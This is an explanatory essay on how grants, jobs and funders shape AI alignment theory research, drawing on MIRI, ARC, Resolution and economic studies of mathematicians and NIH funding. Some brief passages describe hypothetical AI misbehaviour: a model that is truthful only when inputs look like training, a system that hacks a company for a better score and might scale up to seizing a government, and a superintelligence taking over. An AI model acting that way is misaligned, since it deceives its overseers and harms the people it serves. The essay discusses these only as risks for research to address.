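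The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offered smaller grants, of £50,000 to £200,000, to researchers at universities and nonprofits. These were also paid in arrears. The fund concentrated on security problems such as misuse and cyber-attacks, so it was a poor match for most alignment theory, although it also considered proposals on other topics.

### Rejected applicants and people who never applied

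AISI turned down at least 740 applications to the Alignment Project, but these figures don't show how many came from theorists. Suppose that 30 of the 60 awards went to theory. If theorists had sent 200 of the 800 applications, 15 percent of their applications would have succeeded, which would suggest that funders favoured theory. If they had sent 500, only 6 percent would have succeeded, which would suggest that theorists found it harder to get funding than other applicants did.

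Given the number of institutions involved, many of the applicants AISI rejected were probably academics who continued their usual work, so not every rejected application represents a theorist without a job. A rejected professor might lose a postdoctoral researcher, while a rejected independent researcher might have to leave the field. A list of successful projects does not show which outcome followed a rejection.

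Unsuccessful applicants may not know why they were rejected, because AISI gave them no individual feedback. Those on the shortlist had received comments while they were improving their proposals, but someone who missed the shortlist could not tell whether the reviewers disliked the idea, doubted the applicant or preferred other proposals. This makes it hard to decide whether to revise the proposal, look for a stronger partner or give up.

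Grant records also leave out everyone who did not apply. An independent researcher might have read the rule about employment contracts and decided not to apply. Others may not have heard about the call in the six weeks it was open, or may have been unable to afford to wait until January for a first payment. Some people had secure jobs and didn't need a grant. The number of theorists without funding could therefore be much larger or much smaller than an estimate based on rejections.

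Adding up successful grants can overcount researchers, because one project may have several funders. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an empirical paper about an intermediate stage in training language models, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Someone who counted the projects on each funder's list could count the same researchers twice. The error could be larger for independent theorists, because one person's income for a year may come from two grants, a few large donors and a hundred people on Patreon.

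## What researchers and funders say about the effect on research

Researchers and funders disagree about whether the shortage of theoretical positions harms alignment research. Some think the shortage pushes researchers towards less important problems. Others think that theoretical work has been given fair consideration, that the field lacks leaders rather than money for salaries, or that AI systems will soon do much of the work.

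### Easy problems and central ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy to make progress on, not because humanity's survival may depend on them. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

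His main explanation is a kind of selection that doesn't require bad motives. For example, suppose 50 newcomers take up a central problem and 50 take up an easy one. After a year, 5 people have visible results on the central problem and 30 on the easy one. If only those 35 get another grant or a job, work on the central problem falls from half the field to a seventh in one round. Those who remain then teach the next newcomers what they know.

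MATS's May 2024 report on talent needs had already drawn a similar objection. Funders of independent researchers had told MATS that they saw plenty of talented applicants, but would rather see proposals on a few established directions than many speculative ones. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked at MIRI for seven years, replied that the most useful ideas would probably come from outside the established directions. He thought funders rely on people they trust, whose sense of what matters comes from thousands of small conversations, so a proposal to pay a bright young person for three years without a plan seems unimportant before anyone assesses it. He added that because nobody funds such people, few of them apply, and funders see little demand.

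Another reader asked people to imagine a field with 10,000 researchers in interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and ideas for further work would be in interpretability, and most researchers would sincerely call it the most promising direction. A training programme that prepared people for the available jobs would train almost nobody in agent foundations, whatever the subject's merits.

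The best reply came from someone at MATS, who said the report described the jobs that existed, not the ones that ought to exist. He agreed that theorists had few opportunities and encouraged critics to found organisations, mentor people, publish concrete agendas and lobby funders. Even with far more money to give away, he wasn't sure he would offer young researchers unconditional stipends of one to three years. He thought they would also need mentors, colleagues and a way to find out whether their ideas were good.

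He suggested PhDs as a way to pay for exploratory work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help, because advisers want publications. He knew about a dozen professors on one list of potential supervisors, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support open-ended research. He also pointed out that applicants for a PhD fellowship in the field were asked for a technical specification of their proposed research, which nobody can write before finding an approach.

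Geoffrey Irving, now at Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory because their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He says companies used to be a bit dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still aren't doing it. More money for theorists outside the companies would not change this directly, though good results from those theorists might.

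The selection argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the neglected problems are the central ones, which Wentworth mostly assumed. People without results leave in either case, so it would be hard to tell from outside whether a field was abandoning difficult problems or unproductive ones.

### MIRI's judgement that time is short

MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, provide the most important support for the view that the theory was unlikely to produce useful results. They had set up the agent foundations team, so they understood the work and had reason to want it to succeed. MIRI attributed their loss of confidence to rapid progress in AI capabilities.

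Readers objected when MIRI (2024) announced the split in its newsletter. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work, and he expected it to sponsor more.

One reader found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's policy goal, an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. A halt is more useful if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment, so people who think they can achieve a halt should find slow research more attractive. Bensinger said MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable only during a pause, if they were promising and suited the organisation, which makes it harder to explain the decision by deadlines alone. The leaders must also have doubted that this team would succeed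 with more time, or that MIRI was the right place for it.

Another reader had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, partly so that the theory would be ready when AI systems could help with it. After talking to the researchers, he changed his mind. He thought they would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than at an organisation with little hope for their research.

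But the new institution was slow to appear. Supporters set up AFFINE, which Demski later joined, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. They received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers were still applying for money separately. Because no other employer was of similar size, MIRI's decision about what it should pay for itself affected most of the salaried jobs in the subject.

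MIRI's verdict also may not apply to alignment theory in general. Some researchers accept that the work MIRI used to fund probably won't yield many useful results, but are more hopeful about singular learning theory or Wentworth's theory of concepts, which developed largely outside MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky had also become pessimistic about nearly all existing alignment research, and Benson-Tilsen had the impression that MIRI thought roughly none of it deserved much hope. If so, their decision is weak evidence that agent foundations is a worse investment than experiments on current models.

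### Christiano's case for funding theory now

Paul Christiano also expects powerful AI before long, but he concludes that now is a good time to work on theory. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects careful monitoring and other stopgaps to give researchers months or years more, not decades. People would spend much of that time on emergencies, and AI systems might still produce poor conceptual research that looks good in the short term. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

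Christiano doesn't expect researchers to learn much by waiting for a failure and studying what went wrong. He thinks a system that tries to take over a government could be a scaled-up version of one that hacks a company to get a better score, with nothing conceptually new in between. He also thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits the systems of 2026 well, which gives him some confidence that today's theory will still apply to later ones.

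ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume in their own subjects. For example, if a hypothetical language model solves a certain kind of random mathematics problem 90 percent of the time, researchers should be able to predict that rate by analysing how the model works, without running it on examples. Christiano considers this assumption very likely to be true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, so a similar search might find explanations too. He thinks this is less likely than not.

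He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

That reduction of 0.4 percentage points may seem small for a 10 percent chance of a major success. One reason is that some of that chance might remain even if ARC waited. If success would halve a takeover risk of 20 percent, a 10 percent chance of success would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. A reduction of 0.4 points would then mean that doing the work now accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points in the chance of success, leaving aside the smaller benefits that Christiano also counts.

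For a team of five researchers, even 0.4 points would be an extraordinary return. But these are the personal estimates of a director who is recruiting, and there is no record of similar projects against which to check the 10 percent chance. If the true chance were 1 percent and nothing else changed, the benefit would fall to about 0.04 points.

Christiano says one of the main arguments against working at ARC is that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but companies might apply them so badly that AI systems take over anyway. He considers this fairly likely. In that case, better monitoring and security would probably do more good than a new theory. One critic objected that companies have hardly any alignment methods to scale up, and that they mostly reward models for behaviour that looks vaguely good. If the critic is right, the estimate of 20 to 30 percent is too low and the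 case for a new approach is stronger.

### Whether the field lacks salaries or leaders

People who run organisations often say that money is not what holds them back. Employers told MATS that they lacked senior researchers, and Irving said that UK AISI, a government body, found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. Its difficulty was not a lack of paid posts, though senior researchers may have had better-paid alternatives.

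The argument predates the recent growth in funding. In the months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, ending a large source of donations, a machine learning researcher described a field with many short programmes for newcomers and few organisations for them to join. He blamed a shortage of senior people. He said that starting an organisation takes experience, good judgement and a research agenda, and he doubted that many juniors could acquire these on their own with a grant. He added that two years of unsuccessful independent research leave a person with very little to show an employer, whereas even a mediocre PhD is still a qualification.

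The best reply is that senior researchers get their start in junior jobs. In the same discussion, one participant guessed that the best newcomers would be ready to lead teams after a year or two of their own research. Another noted that former staff of existing AI labs had founded Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. On this account, the current shortage of leaders is partly due to a lack of junior posts a few years ago.

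Theorists hired in 2024 would be ready to lead a programme in 2028, assuming they need about four years in a post first. But in 2024 MIRI's team broke up, the Future of Humanity Institute closed and ARC paused hiring. Resolution is looking for research directors when the field has had few chances to train them, and more money in 2026 can't quickly change that.

Resolution could, however, bring in people who trained elsewhere. Irving hopes to recruit very strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment. He argues that the world has never really put its best researchers on the problem, and that skill at inventing definitions may transfer between fields. If such people come and do well, a lack of well-paid posts was at least part of the problem. If Resolution mostly hires from ARC and other existing groups, or leaves its senior posts empty, the explanation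 based on leadership will look more plausible.

### AI systems that do mathematics

Resolution expects AI systems to change how much a theorist can do. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing formal proofs. An experiment is harder to judge, because it can run correctly and still be misleading. Irving therefore thinks theory may be easier to automate than empirical research.

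Irving describes an arrangement in which a person proposes a definition or a simplified model of an alignment problem, and AI systems then suggest conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests. If the definition is bad, the person can find out in days and try another. Irving thinks some of the missing definitions may need only fairly shallow mathematics, so a good theorist could make progress on one in six months or a year.

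Some recent results support the mathematical part of this plan. Resolution's founders cite the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a dramatic example of research by AI models. But that system worked alone on many well-defined problems, while the founders expect their work to begin with people and machines gradually building one large object together. They suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think machines can't yet do this as well as the best researchers.

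The effect on jobs depends on what funders want. Suppose a theorist spends 30 percent of a project choosing definitions and questions, and 70 percent proving and checking results. If software makes the proving and checking ten times faster, a project takes 37 percent as long, so a theorist can finish 2.7 times as many. A funder who wants a fixed number of results then needs 63 percent fewer theorists, but one who wants as much progress as possible before superintelligence arrives gets 2.7 times as much progress for each salary and might hire more people.

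In either case, skill at long technical proofs would become less valuable to employers relative to skill at finding the right question. This could help researchers in agent foundations, who spend much of their time on definitions, but only if employers can tell a good definition from a bad one. The change could also make the subject harder to enter. Resolution's founders write that researchers now acquire their judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. If machines take over the routine proofs that students used to practise on, fewer people may acquire it.

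Resolution's founders themselves raise a serious objection to relying on automation. They expect their theories to be simplified enough that even a formal proof will leave room for doubt, and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

Irving, who helped write the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explained the difficulty with an example. Suppose a company makes a mistake in 20 percent of its attempts to build a more capable system and in 20 percent of its attempts to align one. The capability mistakes produce a weak system, which the company notices and fixes. A mistake in aligning a superintelligent system could let it take over, with no chance to try again. Automated research can improve steadily when errors are visible, but the most dangerous alignment errors may not be visible until it is too late to fix them.

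### What MIRI's former researchers did next

After losing his post at MIRI, Demski returned to tiling before he had found any funding, as he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. His choice is evidence against the view that jobs determine what people study, since on that view researchers who lost posts there should have moved to better-funded subjects.

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI theorist, also continued with abstract mathematics. In November 2025 Demski's post *Condensation* introduced readers to Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which concerns how a mind should posit hidden variables to explain what it observes. The theory resembles Wentworth's in its goals and methods, which gives it a natural audience. But Wentworth's subject is not well funded, so money is a poor explanation for Eisenstat's choice.

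According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concluded after seven years at MIRI that he wasn't smart enough to solve the problem, and he doesn't think anyone alive is. He changed subject and in late 2024 founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he hopes some of the resulting people will be intelligent enough to understand advanced AI and keep its goals compatible with human survival. He thinks there may be time for this because he puts the odds of AI turning against humanity by 2050 at only about 20 percent.

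Benson-Tilsen seems to have changed his beliefs first and looked for money afterwards, so money is a poor explanation for his move from AI alignment to germline engineering. In his funding proposal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he said that he had raised nothing and was living on his savings. Donors eventually appeared, and his Manifund profile, where he describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI", shows a balance of $79,517. Mother Jones also reports that the idea of enhancing children's intelligence has attracted interest and money from technology billionaires. MIRI's loss of interest in agent foundations may have affected when he moved.

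Two people from other parts of MIRI also stayed in technical research. Jeremy Gillen, who was on a different research team there, describes his current work as mostly something like agent foundations. Another former employee left a salaried job at MIRI early in 2026 to work full time on technical alignment research, which MIRI no longer prioritised, and was waiting to hear about a grant.

These cases are evidence against the simple claim that people work on whatever pays, but they are few and probably not typical. People who keep publishing theory are easier to find than those who took ordinary programming jobs, who may never announce it. People who had spent years on an unfashionable subject were also unlikely to give it up just because it paid badly. Scott Garrabrant planned to continue as an independent researcher, but that is not evidence of what he managed to do.

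### How research programmes have changed

Market pressure should also push the surviving programmes towards work that funders want to support. Several have moved their work closer to today's AI models since 2021, though their members give other reasons for the change.

In 2021 ARC's central question was how to get a model to report the information it has, and by 2026 it was how to explain a neural network's behaviour. Truthful reporting is still a concern, and one of Christiano's examples is a model that gives truthful answers only when its input looks like training. ARC has recently spent little time on how to use explanations to improve training, because Christiano expects finding explanations to be harder.

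This looks more like a response to what ARC has learned than to its funders, since the 2026 goal is no easier to pitch to them. Christiano now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment research, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. The recent progress of AI systems is also an obvious explanation for ARC's search for someone to lead automation.

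The causes are harder to separate for Timaeus. In 2023 it presented its research mainly as a way to understand how structure forms inside a network during training. By 2026 its researchers were also choosing training data to steer which structures form. New results explain this change well, because Timaeus had by then applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters, and it had little reason to try steering large models before it could measure them. But funding considerations would have favored the same change. A funder worried about superintelligence within a few years has more reason to pay for a method that can change current models than for one that only describes them. Research groups also have an incentive to present every change of direction as the result of a discovery.

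Money had a clearer role in the change from UK AISI's alignment team to Resolution. Irving describes the team's strategy at AISI as a bet on building up the field, and Resolution's as a shift towards machines. The founders point to rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and mathematical results like the one on Erdős's conjecture, which changed what they thought was possible. But they could not have acted on this at the same scale without a very large grant. Irving himself left AISI for family reasons, because it was better for his partner to return to the United States.

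Resolution's description of agent foundations shows how funding might change a subject without excluding it. Irving thinks agent foundations could help people model the limits of very capable systems, or systems that reason about themselves, and that what they learn could improve methods for supervising AI. He also said that a few people working on an area could be enough.

Wentworth and David Lorell have changed direction without moving closer to current practice. *The Plan* (2025) says they spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, the first mathematical part of their theory of concepts. In 2025 they turned mainly to finding the next step, a search they call wide open and very exploratory. They intend to stay with foundational questions until very late in the development of AI. Their results explain the change better than funding does, since a vague search for a new idea is about the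 hardest kind of project to describe in a grant application.

The job market probably doesn't strongly affect what established theorists study, because they already have a reputation, a few loyal donors and a subject they care about. A newcomer who likes both tiling and interpretability has none of these, and will find many more mentors, fellowships and jobs in interpretability. To measure the job market's effect on newcomers, a training programme would have to ask applicants what they most wanted to study, then check what all of them, including those it rejected, were working on a few years later.

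## What studies of other sciences show about jobs and choice of problem

Even a careful survey of newcomers probably couldn't measure the job market's effect within alignment theory, because the field is too small. If 20 theorists lost their posts and 20 kept them, and 42 percent of the first group changed subject against 30 percent of the second, the difference would be only two or three people. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. A researcher would need about 250 people in each group to detect a 12-point gap reliably, and only around 40 people did alignment theory in late 2025. Economists have looked for similar effects in mathematics and biomedicine, where there are records of what thousands of scientists published and who paid them.

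### More mathematicians for the same number of posts

The closest parallel is American mathematics after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades with little Western contact and specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the borders opened, just over 1,000 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Few experts had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with this competition in mind. The episode is close to an experiment because, depending on their field, Americans gained anywhere from almost no new rivals to many.

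The economists Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 Americans who had published before 1990. They gave each one an overlap score, the correlation between the fields that person had published in and the fields that Soviet mathematicians had published in. Then they estimated, in simplified form:

papers per year = own usual level + year effect + experience effect + θ × (after 1992) × overlap

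The first three terms on the right allow for differences between people, years and career stages. θ is the extra change in output after 1992 for someone whose work overlapped fully with the Soviets', compared with someone whose work didn't overlap at all. The estimate was −0.133, or about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time, so the loss was about a third.

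This figure describes an extreme case. Among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest overlap was 0.63, and the average among American thesis supervisors was 0.09. At 0.09, the predicted loss is only 0.2 papers, or 3 percent. The losses were concentrated among the people who were most exposed. Borjas and Doran used output before 1992 to project what each group would have published from 1992 to 1999:

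| Group | Projected papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The most exposed quarter published 21 percent less than projected. With the émigrés' papers included, the total is so close to the projection that the difference could be chance. The influx therefore changed who wrote American mathematics but did not clearly increase how much was written. The projections are rough, though, since the least exposed quarter published 39 percent more than projected.

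The number of research posts barely changed. Departments that award doctorates employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell in the leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all refused. The unemployment rate among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991.

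Early-career mathematicians lost the most. For mathematicians with full overlap, the chance of publishing a last paper in any given year rose by about 50 percent after 1992. It roughly tripled for those within ten years of their first paper and showed no clear change for the more experienced groups. Borjas and Doran couldn't tell whether those who stopped publishing had stopped doing mathematics or could no longer get it published.

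Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institution if their department later hired an émigré, but older ones were not. People of all ages who left such departments went, on average, to institutions that published 91 percent fewer papers. That figure probably overstates the émigrés' effect, because many of them joined elite departments, and almost anyone who leaves an elite department ends up somewhere that publishes less.

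The émigrés competed for jobs, and both they and the mathematicians who stayed behind also began to compete for space in Western journals. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived. Losses also tended to be larger where mathematicians already published in more international journals, but this was clear on only two of the three measures of overlap. A comparison of ten countries is weak evidence about how much of the damage came through the job market.

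### What the Soviet influx has in common with alignment theory

As in the market for mathematicians, the number of posts in alignment theory did not respond to the number of good candidates before 2026. Both fields ended up with more people per post. Mathematics gained candidates, while agent foundations lost posts when MIRI's team broke up, and courses have since trained more people who might want one. The mathematicians' experience suggests that people without an established position leave first.

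Losing a given share of posts could reduce total output more in alignment theory than the influx of émigrés did in mathematics. The émigrés who displaced Americans were exceptionally productive, averaging 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, and their output roughly replaced what was lost. When an employer of alignment theorists closes, no new researchers arrive to replace the lost output. American mathematicians could also move to a less prestigious university and continue at a slower pace, whereas agent foundations has no large second tier of employers.

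Small groups may also suffer when one person leaves. Borjas and Doran summarise earlier research which found that the coauthors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died. Doctoral students in Germany did worse after leading scientists left during the Nazi era, but a later study found no such loss among the colleagues who stayed. The effect seems to depend mostly on whether people worked directly with the person who left, which may be true of everyone in a group of five.

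For the expansion of 2026, the useful part of this research is a simple model. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, suppose that a mathematician's productivity depends partly on other people's ideas and partly on a share of posts, computers and other resources. If the number of mathematicians grows by m percent, the productivity of an additional mathematician changes by

(φ − α) × m if resources stay fixed, or φ × m if they grow at the same rate.

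φ measures how much new people's ideas help everyone, and α measures how much the work depends on resources. With invented values of 0.1 for φ and 0.3 for α, a 10 percent increase in people lowers productivity by 2 percent if resources are fixed, but raises it by 1 percent if resources grow at the same rate. American mathematics after 1992, when Soviet mathematicians were arriving, looks like the first case. If Resolution hires outside mathematicians into new posts, alignment theory could look more like the second, and existing theorists would benefit from the newcomers' presence. If the newcomers mostly compete for existing posts, alignment theory would more likely resemble the Soviet case.

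### Which mathematicians changed field

Americans in the exposed fields also became more likely to work on something else. Borjas and Doran separated the ten fields where Soviet mathematicians had published most from the other 63, and sorted Americans by the field of their first paper. Before the Soviet collapse, a later paper by someone who had started in one of the ten fields had a 30 to 35 percent chance of being outside them. By 2005 the chance was about 50 percent. Americans who had started elsewhere wrote about a fifth of their later papers in the ten fields, and this share barely changed.

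After allowing for individual, year and experience effects, the exposed group's probability of writing outside its original group of fields rose by about 12 percentage points relative to other Americans. Changing field takes effort, so a mathematician has reason to do it only if the expected gain justifies that effort. The increase suggests that, for those who moved, competition from the émigrés outweighed the chance to learn their new theorems and methods, which could have drawn Americans towards the émigrés' fields.

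Jobs account for only part of the 12-point shift, because mathematicians outside the United States and the former Soviet Union also shifted, by 9.4 points, which was 3.1 points less than the Americans. Other countries had also received émigrés, but fewer for their size. Borjas and Doran used the difference to estimate that the influx alone shifted Americans by 7.5 points. Their estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the influx and that newly available Soviet ideas affected every country equally. A purely American trend in the popularity of these fields would also distort it.

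The most productive mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields. The estimated effect fell to about zero around the top 1 percent by output, possibly because these people gained the most from contact with the émigrés. Borjas and Doran had to guess who had tenure by checking whether ten years had passed since a person's first paper. Mathematicians who probably had tenure by this test were 3.5 percentage points less likely to publish outside their original group of fields for the first time, but tenure made no clear difference on the other measure of switching.

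New American mathematicians also moved away from Soviet-style fields. About 33 percent wrote their first paper in one of these fields in 1989, compared with about 22 percent in 2007. Relative to newcomers in other countries, the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points after 1992. These newcomers had no earlier specialty to give up, so their shift is a better guide to how students choose a field than their supervisors' behaviour.

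A shift of 5.5 percentage points would be very hard to detect in alignment. On Iliad's course, it would be about two people in a cohort of 37, or ten of the roughly 180 people who may have taken part in 2026. But agent foundations groups had only about 8 full-time equivalents in late 2025, so even a weak effect on newcomers could change the field a great deal.

The consequences of switching might also be worse in alignment. The mathematicians left crowded fields for less crowded ones, which spread people over more problems, whereas a theorist who can't find a post and moves to interpretability leaves a nearly empty field for a crowded one. Borjas and Doran do not conclude that even the mathematicians' moves were good for mathematics as a whole, since researchers who choose a field for their own careers ignore how their choice affects others.

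Changing fields took years, and longer after 1992. Before then, Americans from Soviet-style fields typically published their first paper outside those fields 2.3 years after their previous paper. Afterwards, the gap was 5.1 years. For people moving in the other direction, it rose from 2.2 to 3.4 years. With more controls, the extra delay for those leaving Soviet-style fields was about a year. Learning a new field may have caused the delay, or people already struggling to publish may have been more likely to move. Either way, a theorist on a typical alignment contract of 6 to 12 months would probably run out of money before producing anything in a new area.

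### How much money it takes to change a topic

Funders can also reserve money for a particular topic and invite applications, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, sometimes does. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million, Myers reports in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019).

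According to ACSH, an American group that writes about science and health, he measured how far each call was from a scientist's existing work by comparing the words in the scientist's published abstracts with the call's research objectives. He used NIH data from 2002 to 2009. The more often scientists apply for distant topics when the money is good, the less it costs to redirect them.

Scientists required a substantial amount of expected funding to change topic even slightly. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $2 million grant with a 20 percent chance of success is worth $400,000. The American Economic Association reports in its summary of the research that similarity to past work mattered much more than money in scientists' decisions to apply.

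Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on an economics blog, quotes the abstract of Myers's earlier draft, in which a change of one standard deviation required four times as much funding, an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply a starting level of about $330,000. Myers called a change of this size "qualitatively small". The published abstract doesn't give a price, so the draft figure is best read as rough.

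Shared vocabulary is an imperfect measure of shared subject matter. Scientists can describe old work in the words of a new funding call, which would make a change look larger than it was, and two groups can study the same problem in different words. Applying for a grant also doesn't show that a scientist will change what they work on for the next ten years.

The dollar figure does not apply to alignment theory, because biomedical money pays for laboratories and staff, while a theorist's main cost is a salary. If the ratio of four did apply, a theorist living on $100,000 a year would need about $400,000 to make a modest change of topic. Resolution pays some of its researchers that much, but most of the field's grants and jobs do not. Biomedical scientists could ignore a call and apply for an ordinary grant on their own topic. A theorist with only two or three possible funders may have to choose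 between changing topic and leaving, and Myers's estimate doesn't cover that choice.

The finding that established scientists are hard to redirect is more likely to hold elsewhere. It fits the behavior of Demski and Eisenstat, who kept working on abstract theory after MIRI stopped paying them. It suggests that a funder who wants more work on tiling will get more by finding people who already do something similar than by offering interpretability researchers a modest bonus. Newcomers should be cheaper to influence, judging by the first papers of young mathematicians.

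Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His 2018 draft had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal, so the case for targeted money looks slightly better in the published version. The Alignment Project seems to have worked partly in this way, since several of its grants went to economists and statisticians who could bring methods they already used. A call for proposals has fewer such people to attract when there is no established group of experts nearby, as may be true of some problems in agent foundations.

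### Long support for people and short grants for projects

Funders also influence what people study through the terms of their support. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints biomedical researchers for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and a failed project makes renewal difficult. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared the careers of scientists under the two systems.

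The institute picks people who are already outstanding, so they would probably have done well on any kind of grant. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated how likely each scientist was to be appointed, given his or her record, and gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the appointees. They also compared changes over time instead of levels. If an appointee went from two highly cited papers a year to four while similar NIH scientists went from two to three, only one extra paper a year would count as an effect of the appointment.

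On this comparison, the institute's researchers produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH scientists, and their work also moved into new areas. The move into new areas is the more important result for understanding how funding affects the choice of problem, because it suggests that some scientists on ordinary grants were avoiding directions they would otherwise have explored.

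The method can correct only for differences that appear in the record. A selection committee might notice an exciting unpublished result or an unusually good research plan, in which case the scientist would have improved even without the appointment. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a blog post on the two systems, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It also reports that Azoulay was unsure how well the model would scale beyond a small elite. The appointments also combine long support with freedom, tolerance of failure and prestige, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

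Alignment theory also needs funders who will wait for results, but the institute could choose among many scientists with long records of success, and few alignment theorists have such records. The result supports giving several years of open-ended money to someone with an established record in the field. It provides little evidence for or against Benson-Tilsen's idea of paying a promising young person for three years without a plan, because the institute did not fund people on those terms.

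*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) avoids the selection problem by using hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. The study asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how each grant would change their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants reduced the emphasis on speed.

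People may not behave as they say they would, especially when their own salary is at stake. The survey also randomised the grants but not tenure, so tenured professors may have answered differently because they were older or more confident in their ideas. With those reservations, Myers and Tham suggest that job security and long grants work best together. Most theorists outside universities have neither, so a funder who extends their grants from one year to two might get less hurried work from them, but not much more risk-taking.
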